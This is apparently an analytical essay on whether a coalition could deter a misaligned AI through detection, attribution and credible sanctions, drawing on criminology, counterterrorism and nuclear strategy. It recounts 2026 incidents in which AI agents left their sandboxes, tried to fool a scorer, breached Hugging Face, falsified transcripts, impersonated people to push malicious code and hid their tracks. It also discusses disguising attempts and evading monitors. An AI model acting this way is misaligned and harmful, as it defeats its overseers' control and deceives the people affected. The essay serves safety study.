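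Manheim concedes that a superintelligence might not care about the agreement, but answers that building an AI with so little regard for shared norms would be even more foolish. That is persuasive if the AI turns out hostile to everyone, but less so for a developer who expects to build an AI that obeys only its makers, since that developer would see the AI's indifference to the agreement as an advantage. Manheim calls such a system untrustworthy and self-defeating for its creators, but a developer willing to break a treaty may not agree. He claims only that the statement would shift incentives "at least marginally". The statement would not deter a paperclip AI that already existed, because it would not change what that AI stood to gain or lose.

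### Copies and backups

The threat of destruction also deters an AI less if it has copies. If an identical copy on another continent would carry on its work, destroying one instance takes away only what the copy can't replace. Kolt notes that AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary agent, could already create other agents to help with its tasks. He also cites a warning by Chan and colleagues that stopping an agent may require acting against its sub-agents too.

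Suppose the AI with the linear goal has a backup that, after a failed attempt, has an even chance of regaining the tenth that compliance would have brought. L is then 0.05 instead of 0, and the break-even chance of success falls from 0.1 to about 0.053. If the backup has a 90% chance, it falls to about 0.011. An AI certain that its backup would recover the full tenth would again lose nothing by trying and failing.

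Small remnants matter more to an AI with a square-root goal. Suppose the coalition destroys everything except a hidden copy with 1% of the resources. For the linear goal, the break-even chance drops only from 0.1 to 0.091. For the square-root goal, 1% of the resources is worth 0.1, and the break-even chance drops from 0.32 to 0.24. This kind of AI is generally easier to deter, but the coalition loses much of that advantage if its punishment isn't thorough.

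Every copy of the paperclip AI cares about the same total number of paperclips, so anything that lowers the total is a loss to all of them. A human gang member, by contrast, may not care much if the police arrest the others. The coalition can therefore influence all the copies by threatening things they all depend on, such as chip supplies, electricity and steel, without tracking down each one.

### Threatening a cause

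Counterterrorism has produced the fullest discussion of how to threaten opponents who are hard to find and may be willing to die. After the attacks of September 2001, many analysts concluded that deterrence would not work against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) identifies three reasons given for this view: terrorists are irrational, they are too motivated to fear punishment, and they have no "return address" for retaliation. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that groups willing to use terror usually choose their methods strategically, and that a state can threaten a group's political aims even when its members don't fear for their lives.

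A state can set back a group's cause without finding its members. It can aid the government the group is fighting, support the group's rivals, restrict its fund-raising or press other states not to make concessions. The coalition could use similar methods against an AI with hidden copies. Even if the coalition didn't find every copy, it could reduce the number of paperclips they could make by denying them steel.

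Trager and Zagorcheva argue that strong motivation increases this leverage, because people who care intensely about a cause don't want to expose it to even a small risk. The break-even formula supports only the weaker conclusion that strength of motivation makes no difference when the prize and the punishment both consist of paperclips. If the AI came to value every paperclip a thousand times as much, W, C and L would all be a thousand times larger and s* would stay the same. Caring intensely about paperclips would defeat only a threat against something else the agent values, such as its life.

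The group must also have something to gain from restraint, which, as Schelling argued, requires some overlap between its interests and the state's. Trager and Zagorcheva sort groups by how strongly motivated they are and by whether the state could accommodate some of their aims. They regard deterrence as impossible when a highly motivated group's preferences are exactly opposed to the state's. At most, they write, such a group might wait while it prepares a larger attack. For the United States, they place only parts of al-Qaida in this category.

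Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines. In 2000 the Philippine army attacked it with full force and captured its main base, but the group kept fighting. After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments tried to separate it from al-Qaida and an allied network, Jemaah Islamiah. They threatened to add the Front to the American list of terrorist organisations, and the American ambassador warned that its region could lose $30 million in aid. Meanwhile, the Philippine government kept negotiating over greater autonomy. In November 2002, the Front promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks, and it later gave the army intelligence for strikes against other militants.

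For comparison, Trager and Zagorcheva describe a 2002 operation against another Philippine group, Abu Sayyaf, involving about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers. The operation killed several hundred of the group's members, but most of the leaders survived and the violence moved to another island.

The contrast suggests that threatening a group's cause works better than simply using force, but the two groups were not alike. Abu Sayyaf, by Trager and Zagorcheva's own account, mainly wanted ransom money. The Front received threats and offers together, so it's hard to say how much the threats achieved. It also cared more about a local aim than about helping al-Qaida, and the United States had little reason to oppose that aim. The paperclip AI has no second aim, so the coalition would have to threaten one source of paperclips to protect another, for example by threatening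 to cut off the AI's wire if it seized the steelworks.

Some of their other advice needs less adjustment. They suggest concentrating on financiers and other supporters, who may be less committed than the fighters. An AI may need data centre operators, suppliers and other human helpers, who have ordinary things to lose. They also recommend threatening to act early in the preparation, when success is still uncertain. Suppose an AI with the square-root goal must get through five stages, with a 75% chance of success at each. At the outset its overall chance is 24%, below its break-even chance of 32%, so the threat deters it. With one stage left, its chance is 75%, and the same threat no longer deters it.

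A third suggestion may work less well against AI agents. A state that can't punish two groups at once could threaten to concentrate on whichever proves more dangerous. Each group would then try to be less violent than the other, and Trager and Zagorcheva think the groups would have no reason to trust each other enough to coordinate. Two copies of the paperclip AI might have a strong reason to trust each other, since they want the same thing.

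All this advice assumes that terrorists care most about political results. *What Terrorists Really Want* calls this the strategic model and describes it as the dominant paradigm in terrorism studies. Real groups may not fit this model, but the paperclip AI by definition cares most about achieving its goal.

### Sacred values and backlash

Human opponents may also become more hostile when someone tries to influence them with rewards or punishments. In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants on compromises over issues the participants considered sacred. Offering material incentives increased violent opposition to these compromises, while symbolic compromises by the other side over its own sacred values reduced it.

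An ordinary cost-benefit calculation would predict the reverse for the material offer, because adding something useful to a deal should make it more attractive, or at worst leave a determined opponent unmoved. Ginges and Atran conclude that sacred values can lead people to act on "principles rather than prospects" when the two conflict. The experiments measured reactions to possible compromises, not who would actually take up arms, but they had the advantage of involving people from the two sides of a real conflict. *Reframing Sacred Values*, a related work by Atran and Axelrod, used random surveys of three publics and interviews with leaders, whereas many studies of sacred values rely on American college students.

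These experiments tested offers, but there are signs that threats can provoke a similar reaction. *What Sustains Wars* warns that programmes that rely mainly on material incentives or punishments could backfire with devoted adversaries. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* reports that repression strengthens people's motivation to commit violence against the authorities, even though it may make violence harder to organise, so attacks could become less frequent while more citizens want to carry them out.

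A sacred value resembles a non-negotiable goal, and an AI with such a goal would turn down the coalition's wire just as a believer turns down money for a holy place. But the believer's added hostility to the offer seems to come from how people react to the suggestion that a sacred thing has a price, and a fixed goal doesn't imply that reaction. The paperclip AI would not resent an offer of wire, and a symbolic gesture would not appease it unless the AI learned something useful from the gesture about what the coalition would do next.

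AI systems that learn from human writing might pick up something like resentment, so a coalition shouldn't assume that every AI will react as coolly as the paperclip AI. Even a purely calculating AI could become more defiant after a generous offer if it took the offer as a sign of weakness and raised its estimate of its own chance of success. From outside, this might look much like a person reacting to an offense against their sacred values. An apology might calm the person, but the AI would need evidence that the coalition was still strong.

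## Detecting an attempt and identifying who made it

The coalition can't punish an attempt it doesn't know about, and an AI that expects to go unnoticed has little reason to fear punishment. The factor d is the chance of timely detection and attribution, which requires four things. A person or monitoring system has to notice unusual activity. Somebody has to recognise it as a violation rather than a fault or a routine test. Investigators then have to work out which agent is responsible, and they have to finish before the attempt succeeds.

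Each of these four steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so d is the product of their chances of success. If each step works 90% of the time, d is only about 0.66. In Reay's example of ten AIs sharing the world's computers, the coalition had to stop about 90% of grabs to deter an AI from attempting one. If each step works 97% of the time, d is still only about 0.89, so the coalition falls short even if it always acts on what it learns and its action always works.

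### When a certain penalty comes too late

Suppose the paperclip AI needs ten days to seize the steelworks, after which it is strong enough to protect its mills from any punishment. The coalition is sure to discover the seizure within thirty days of its start, is equally likely to do so on any of those days, and always punishes what it discovers. Although detection is certain, it comes soon enough only 1/3 of the time, so d is 1/3 and the AI's chance of success is 2/3. That is above its break-even chance of 0.2 in the steelworks example, so it should make the attempt. To deter it, the coalition would have to be sure of discovering the seizure within about twelve days. If the limit stayed at thirty days and the AI learned to finish in five, d would fall to 1/6.

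Late detection matters less if a successful attempt doesn't protect the agent from punishment. A burglar caught a year later still goes to prison, because the burglary gave him no power over the court. If the coalition kept an even chance of destroying everything the AI had won, a successful seizure would be worth 250 million paperclips on average instead of 500 million, and the break-even chance of success would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Prompt detection is therefore most important for attempts that would change the balance of power. A patient AI might delay its attempt until detection no longer mattered.

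### Certainty, severity and better disguises

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Becker's model doesn't predict this for a risk-neutral offender. Severity may deter people less because they give little thought to the last years of a long sentence, which may not be true of an AI that plans decades ahead. But certainty would still matter more for the paperclip AI, because the coalition can't threaten it with anything worse than losing everything.

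A higher chance of being caught can also make offenders more careful. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, which *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes as offenders responding to a sanction by changing how they offend rather than whether they do. For example, a drug dealer who learns to spot undercover officers can keep dealing. Bruce Jacobs wrote about restrictive deterrence in a 1996 article on crack dealers, subtitled *Identifying Narcs*.

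This kind of adaptation could defeat a coalition that looked strong enough to deter a grab. Reay's Clippy gets 0.1 of all resources if it cooperates. If the others stop 95% of open grabs, an open grab has an expected value of only 0.05, so Clippy cooperates. But suppose it could spend a fifth of its share on disguising the grab, and the others would stop only 80% of disguised grabs. A disguised grab would then have an expected value of about 0.196, nearly twice that of cooperating. A coalition that estimates d from the careless attempts it catches will overestimate it.

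### The attack on Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 provide unusually detailed evidence about each of the four steps. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found one another through a message board that agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

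METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. It counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

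| Date | Event | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents begin extracting data from Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing which model was responsible | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | 6 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to misbehaving agents, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | 8 |
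| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement | 10 |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines, but it took nine days to identify them.

OpenAI had noticed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package store, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. The company rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says that the leaders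 responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the first one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

Hugging Face also noticed signs of an attack in time but failed to recognise how serious it was. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, its security software pieced the first signals together into evidence of an attack, but did not rate the alert as serious enough to notify the on-call team.

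OpenAI and Hugging Face could identify the attacker only by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Until then, Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. Members of a coalition would find such a match much harder to make if they hid security breaches from one another to avoid embarrassment.

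Despite the delay, OpenAI could still act against the agents, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. But on 19 July, before anyone had made the connection, agents in further test runs gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Agents trying to escape, rather than to pass a test, might have used the delay more effectively.

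Discovery can take much longer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September.

### A check that did not exist

The ExploitGym agents did try to avoid one kind of detection. Under their instructions, they would fail if they reached the answer by any route other than the specified flaw. Using that flaw was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them.

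As far as METR could establish, no such check existed, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to fool it. METR concludes that this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

On this account, the agents' behaviour resembles restrictive deterrence. Their belief in the check discouraged the simplest form of cheating and pushed them towards a much more harmful one. The break-even formula may explain why they kept cheating at all. An agent with an impossible task fails if it obeys the rules or if the scorer catches it cheating. If it cares only about passing, C equals L, its break-even chance is zero, and even a slim chance of fooling the scorer is worth taking. One agent that agreed to sacrifice its own run for the others' research reasoned, "own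 utility maybe already near zero".

Only perfect detection would have solved this problem by itself. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely, which raises C and gives an agent with an impossible task something to lose by cheating.

The attackers' motive is still disputed. Hugging Face's investigators thought they wanted to steal the answers. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, which means many had both motives. AI systems classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

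### Agents that knew the rule

Lemieux and Abouzeid, researchers at Georgetown University, compared 18 incidents from 2026 with the main criminological theories of why people break rules. The incidents involved agents from several developers. Classical deterrence theory requires an offender to anticipate a sanction, and they found no sign in the record that the agents did.

METR's findings mostly support the claim as it applies to human punishment. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. However, the general claim looks too strong, because the agents feared disqualification. A failed test is a mild penalty, but they expected it and changed their behaviour because of it.

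Many of the agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of these went ahead. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it." Others saw the same messages and declined. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote one refusal from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which an agent called the activity "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

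In the refusals these reports quote, the AIs cite ethics or the limits of the task, not fear of punishment. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no such scruples, so the coalition could not count on some of that AI's copies to refuse.

This evidence doesn't show that threats fail to deter AI agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid could study only violations that someone had observed and disclosed, and an agent that held back for fear of punishment would not have produced an incident. The ExploitGym agents also faced little punishment, since the penalty in their instructions was failing the task. An agent that could lose everything it was working for might give more weight to the risk of being caught.

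### Penalties that teach concealment

Developers can discourage misconduct in training by penalising a model when they see signs of it. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the model may learn to hide the signs and continue the misconduct, and they cite experiments in which this happened. They compare this with restrictive deterrence, but only as an analogy, because nobody has shown that training a model and deterring a drug dealer work through the same mechanism.

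A penalty like this can make matters worse while appearing to succeed. Suppose a group of AI agents makes ten forbidden attempts a year and the coalition detects eight of them. After training with penalties, the agents make only five attempts but hide them better, so the coalition detects only two. Known attempts have fallen by three-quarters, while undetected ones have risen from two to three.

In response to Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal to deter machines with sanctions, Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that machines may end up learning evasion if training penalties are the only sanction available. They suggest keeping the signs that developers penalise separate from the signs that they monitor. The warning applies mainly before an AI's goal becomes fixed, when training can still change how it behaves. An AI that learned concealment at that stage would still have that skill in any later conflict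 with the coalition.

### Working out who did it

Even a coalition that recognises an attack at once may not know whom to punish. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which the American research organisation RAND ran four times. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

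Many participants also thought that current capabilities would be inadequate for such an attack. Some thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread through so many systems. The scenario shows how uncertainty about the culprit can delay a response that everyone agrees is urgent, but because it was invented, it can't show how a real government would behave.

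The coalition therefore has to decide how sure it needs to be. If it punishes the paperclip AI whenever it thinks the AI is 60% likely to be guilty, it could wreck an innocent AI's mills in four out of ten such cases. The AI can foresee this, which makes complying less attractive. If the coalition waits until it is 95% sure, it will make fewer mistakes but may lose its chance to act.

A capable AI could exploit this dilemma by making its attempt look like someone else's work. AI agents have already used false identities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount the most serious case, in which an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited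 its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

The ExploitGym agents had trouble identifying even one another. Anyone could post under any name on their message board, and one agent admitted to having impersonated another by accident. At least 19 agents responded by publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. METR could identify the writers much better because it had access to OpenAI's records. It matched a sample of 100 messages with those records and estimated that the agents it was studying had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model. A coalition without access to a developer's records would be in a position closer to the agents' than to METR's.

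The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, apparently as experiments. It found no large-scale falsification but could not rule out having missed some. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see.

If an AI has many copies, the coalition doesn't need to find out which copy carried out the attempt, because a threat to the copies' shared supply of steel affects them all. It only has to establish that the paperclip AI was behind the attempt, and not the toothbrush AI.

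### Whether AI monitors can keep up

An optimist might reply that AI will help the coalition as much as its opponent. Monitoring systems can read far more than human staff can, at any hour, and should improve along with the agents they monitor. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The decisive phase of that attack took half a day, so this would have been ample warning.

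This is the company's own claim, made after it knew what the attack had looked like. The warning on 27 June also reached people who decided to let the test continue. OpenAI's new rules address that failure by requiring responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This requirement may prove as important as the monitoring.

A monitor is more likely to detect a large conspiracy than a lone agent. If it reads one run in five, chosen at random, and recognises every violation it sees, it has a 20% chance of catching a lone agent but an 89% chance of catching at least one member of a group of ten. But detection can be slow. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor covering 20% of samples caught OpenAI models writing themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, but only six weeks later.

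False alarms limit what monitors can do. If a monitor flags one harmless run in a hundred, 20,000 harmless runs produce 200 false alarms. Staff who spend half an hour on each will need 100 hours to clear them, and may dismiss a real attempt along with the rest. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the workload but let more attempts through.

METR used AI reviewers running on GPT-5.6 Sol to work through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, in six days on site. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and says it could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI. But the reviewers overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR also could not rule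 out that the reviewers had lied to it, since the same model had taken part in the attack and might side with other AI systems.

Nobody can yet reliably tell whether detection is keeping up with evasion, because nobody knows how many attempts go unnoticed. When the AI developer Anthropic first searched its records for cases of its models breaking into real systems during tests, it found three. A later review found a fourth, so the first search had found at most 75% of the cases. The earliest known activity of this kind by AI agents was dated to May 2026 until Transluce, an independent group, used public records to trace it back to March, and possibly to November 2025. OpenAI has said that reviewing its own logs will take months.

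All these monitors watched agents running on computers that the developer controlled, an advantage the coalition might lack. The paperclip AI runs its own mills and computers, so the coalition may be unable to read its reasoning or logs. The coalition would then have to rely on outside evidence, such as steel deliveries, electricity use and payments. A large physical build-up would be difficult to hide, but the coalition might not detect an attack carried out entirely through software until it was over.

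## The means of punishment, their cost and whether the threat is believed

Once the coalition knows who took the steelworks, it has to decide whether to punish. Punishment will also hurt the coalition, and the AI has already done what the threat was meant to prevent. If the AI can foresee that the coalition would rather not punish it, the threat won't deter it. The coalition's decision determines r, the chance that it acts on what it has detected.

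In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models an AI's decision whether to steal as a short game. The AI wants paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or use their own resources to take the zinc back and impose a sanction. The AI does best if it steals and people do nothing, and worst if it steals and they sanction it.

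Thompson solves the game backwards, starting with the people's decision and then working out what the AI would do if it could predict that decision. He uses only symbols, but numbers make the method easier to follow. Suppose the coalition loses $50 billion if it lets the AI keep the steelworks. Retaking the steelworks and wrecking the AI's mills might cost the coalition $20 billion or $80 billion.

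| | AI buys its steel | AI seizes the steelworks and keeps it | AI seizes the steelworks and the coalition sanctions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips for the AI | 100 million | 500 million | 0 |
| Coalition's loss, cheap sanctions | 0 | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Coalition's loss, expensive sanctions | 0 | $50 billion | $80 billion |

The sanctions would hurt the AI equally whether they are cheap or expensive for the coalition, but they deter it only if they are cheap. In that case the coalition will impose them, because losing $20 billion is better than losing $50 billion. The AI foresees that seizing the steelworks would leave it with nothing, so it buys its steel instead, and the coalition never has to pay for the sanctions. If the sanctions are expensive, imposing them would only add $30 billion to the coalition's losses. The AI foresees that the coalition won't impose them, so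 it seizes the steelworks.

Thompson concludes that an AI of this moderate strength harms people only when their threat to sanction it is not credible. He adds that people might reasonably tolerate some harm from it, as societies tolerate some crime in Becker's account. But an AI could exploit that tolerance. If every sanction costs $20 billion, the AI can steal $15 billion worth of steel at a time, and the coalition will lose less by overlooking each theft than by punishing it. After ten thefts, the coalition has lost $150 billion. To prevent this, it needs cheaper sanctions for smaller offences, or a policy of treating a series of thefts as a single offence.

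The game also depends on the sanction recovering what the AI stole. If the coalition could wreck the mills for $5 billion but could not get the steelworks back, it would lose $55 billion by punishing and $50 billion by doing nothing. In a single encounter, a punishment that only hurts the AI is not worth even a low price to the coalition. The coalition needs some further benefit, such as recovering the steelworks, preventing the next attempt or discouraging other AIs.

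Thompson reaches a similar result for an AI so strong that it can evade or undo any sanction. People who tried to punish it would lose the zinc and the resources they used in the attempt, so they would never try. He argues that such an AI might still restrain itself because of what it can gain from people's future output.

### Sanctions a coalition could afford

Thompson's examples of sanctions are fines, limits on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond the AI has posted as security for good behaviour. All of them would reduce the number of paperclips the paperclip AI could make. The coalition can also adjust most of them to the offence and lift them if the AI returns what it took.

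A bond also benefits the coalition, which gains by collecting it. If the AI had deposited $10 billion, wrecking the mills without recovering the steelworks would cost the coalition a net $45 billion, less than the $50 billion it would lose by doing nothing. But the coalition would then also gain by accusing an innocent AI. A neutral trustee could remove that temptation by holding the money and destroying it after a proven offence, but the coalition would then lose its reward for punishing.

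Disabling an AI's computer chips is another sanction that would take little effort. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes chips that would stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic signature from an authorised provider. The purpose is to make smuggled chips useless, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. If the paperclip AI ran on such chips, the coalition could punish it without mounting an attack, by withholding the next signature. If every renewal needed the members' consent, a deadlock among them would lead to punishment instead of inaction.

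Hendrycks and his co-authors don't claim these features would be perfectly secure. An AI might steal the signing keys or run on older chips that don't need signatures. The sanction would therefore work best if the coalition had controlled the AI's hardware from the start.

Even a simple sanction becomes expensive if the coalition depends on the AI. If the AI's mills supply most of the wire that members' factories use, cutting off its electricity also closes those factories. If this raises the cost of the sanction from $20 billion to $60 billion, the coalition would lose more than the steelworks is worth to it, and the threat is no longer credible. An AI that expects a confrontation therefore has a reason to make itself useful to the coalition beforehand.

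### Measures of last resort

Limits on electricity and internet access work against an AI in known places, but if copies of it have spread to computers around the world, the coalition may need much more drastic measures. Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity or to the US government.

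Vermeer asked only whether these measures would disrupt or defeat the AI, and deliberately left out attempts to deter or coerce it. The answer still matters for deterrence because it helps determine v, the chance that the coalition's action works.

Attackers could try to destroy the hardware the AI runs on with **high-altitude electromagnetic pulses**. Nuclear warheads exploding in space would send out pulses that induce high voltages in wires and electronic components on the ground. At its strongest, a pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it. But each explosion would produce a field close to this strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. The attackers would also have to wait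 between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

Nuclear explosions could disable an AI's equipment with electromagnetic pulses, but nobody can know how much would fail without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses might do more damage to the electricity grid than to data centres, and people need the grid as much as the AI does. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could leave it better placed than its opponents. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met, especially if the attack had to be global.

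A global internet shutdown would be intended to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. One method is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send data. The US government would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most are probably based abroad. A second method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

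The third method is to disconnect cables and internet exchanges, the buildings where networks pass traffic to each other. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchanges, as well as private cables and satellite links, so some traffic would still get through. None of these methods would destroy the AI. People would have to find and remove it without the internet, while financial systems, emergency services and industrial controls were failing.

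**Specialised AI.** Vermeer considers two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the AI was using and use up their processing power. "Hunter/killer AI" would spread similarly, but would find and delete the rogue AI. These tools would do less direct damage than the other options, and Vermeer rates them relatively more likely to work, though he stresses that they are highly speculative. A hunter that people could reliably control might be too constrained to win. But it could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power.

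Willingness to use these measures isn't enough to deter the AI. Suppose one of them would do $10 trillion of damage and had a 20% chance of stopping the AI. The coalition would be willing to use it, and the threat would be credible, if an AI victory would cost more than $50 trillion. But even if the coalition were certain to detect the AI and act, the AI would still have an 80% chance of success. If it needed only a 20% chance of success to break even, as in the steelworks example, it would go ahead.

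For smaller offences, the threat fails because nobody would believe that the coalition would black out a continent to recover one steelworks. Vermeer expects that less destructive responses, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would be better when the authorities know which computers the AI is using. He also recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, so that coordinated local action could replace some of these desperate global measures.

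### Making an expensive threat believable

Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem. If the Soviet Union had seized West Berlin, the United States could have retaliated only by risking the destruction of its own cities. Schelling and others spent decades looking for ways to make the threat of retaliation believable. Their proposals work less well against an AI that can read the coalition's internal debates, study its past decisions and predict what its leaders will do.

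Schelling's best-known proposal was "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government may be unwilling to start a disaster on purpose but willing to take a step that might lead to one, such as sending warships into a confrontation that neither side fully controls. The other side may then retreat for fear of an accident.

The coalition could threaten to respond to a seizure by risking a disaster that would cost the coalition $500 billion. The steelworks is worth $50 billion to the coalition, so even if the AI were sure to give way, the coalition should accept a total risk of no more than 10%. The AI would make 500 million paperclips if it stayed and the disaster didn't happen, and 100 million if it withdrew, so it should stay unless the risk of losing everything exceeds 80%. An AI that knows both sides' stakes can see that the coalition will stop long before that point. The tactic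 would work better if losing the steelworks were nearly as bad for the coalition as the disaster.

A *tripwire* makes it harder for the coalition to do nothing. Schelling pointed out that the small Western garrison in Berlin could not have defeated a Soviet attack, but that its soldiers could have died there, and their governments could hardly have ignored their deaths. If the coalition stationed engineers in the steelworks, it would lose lives as well as property in a violent seizure. Suppose this raised the harm of letting the seizure stand from the equivalent of $50 billion to $100 billion. A sanction costing the coalition $80 billion would then be credible. But a tripwire helps only if the AI can't avoid it, and an AI that understands what would provoke people might take over the control systems and send the engineers home unharmed.

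The coalition could instead delegate the decision to someone who cares less about what the coalition would lose by punishing, or to a machine that punishes automatically. A good model of the coalition's leaders would then not help the AI predict the decision, because the leaders would no longer be making it. It would even help the coalition if the AI could inspect the machine and confirm that nobody could stop it.

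Most governments would want a way to override an automatic punishment, though, and an AI that knew about the override would go back to predicting what the leaders would do. Without an override, a false alarm could be disastrous. A machine with a 1% chance each month of wrongly wrecking the AI's mills has about a 45% chance of doing so within five years. If the AI would then lose everything, compliance is worth about 55 million paperclips to it instead of 100 million, and its break-even chance falls from 0.2 to 0.11. The AI therefore has less reason to comply, even though the threat is more certain.

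*Reputation* gives the coalition a reason to punish even when punishment costs more than the immediate loss. If letting one AI keep a steelworks would encourage another to take a second, inaction would cost $100 billion, and the $80 billion sanction would be worthwhile. This reasoning requires a later theft to prevent. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that it can fail if everyone knows how many challengers there will be. The defender gives in to the last challenger because it no longer needs a reputation. Punishing the challenger before that therefore deters no one, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Later economists found that deterrence could be restored if challengers were even slightly unsure whether the defender simply likes to fight. An AI that understood the coalition very well would have less of this doubt. And if the AI's attempt would permanently end the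 coalition's power, the coalition would have no later use for its reputation.

A *graduated response* punishes in small steps instead of threatening anything huge. The coalition might cut the AI's electricity by a tenth each day until the AI returned the steelworks. Each cut would do the coalition little harm, so it could plausibly begin, and continuing would show that it was serious. But if the coalition usually stopped after two cuts, the AI might expect a failed attempt to lose it only a fifth of its 100 million paperclips. L would then be 80 million and the break-even chance only about 0.05. Gradual punishment is also too slow against an AI that needs only ten days to get beyond the coalition's reach.

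Coordinated punishment also requires agreement about when to begin. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and that AI companies' safety frameworks handle escalation inconsistently. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that developers set out escalation procedures in advance and practise them regularly.

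### Threats the coalition would prefer to carry out

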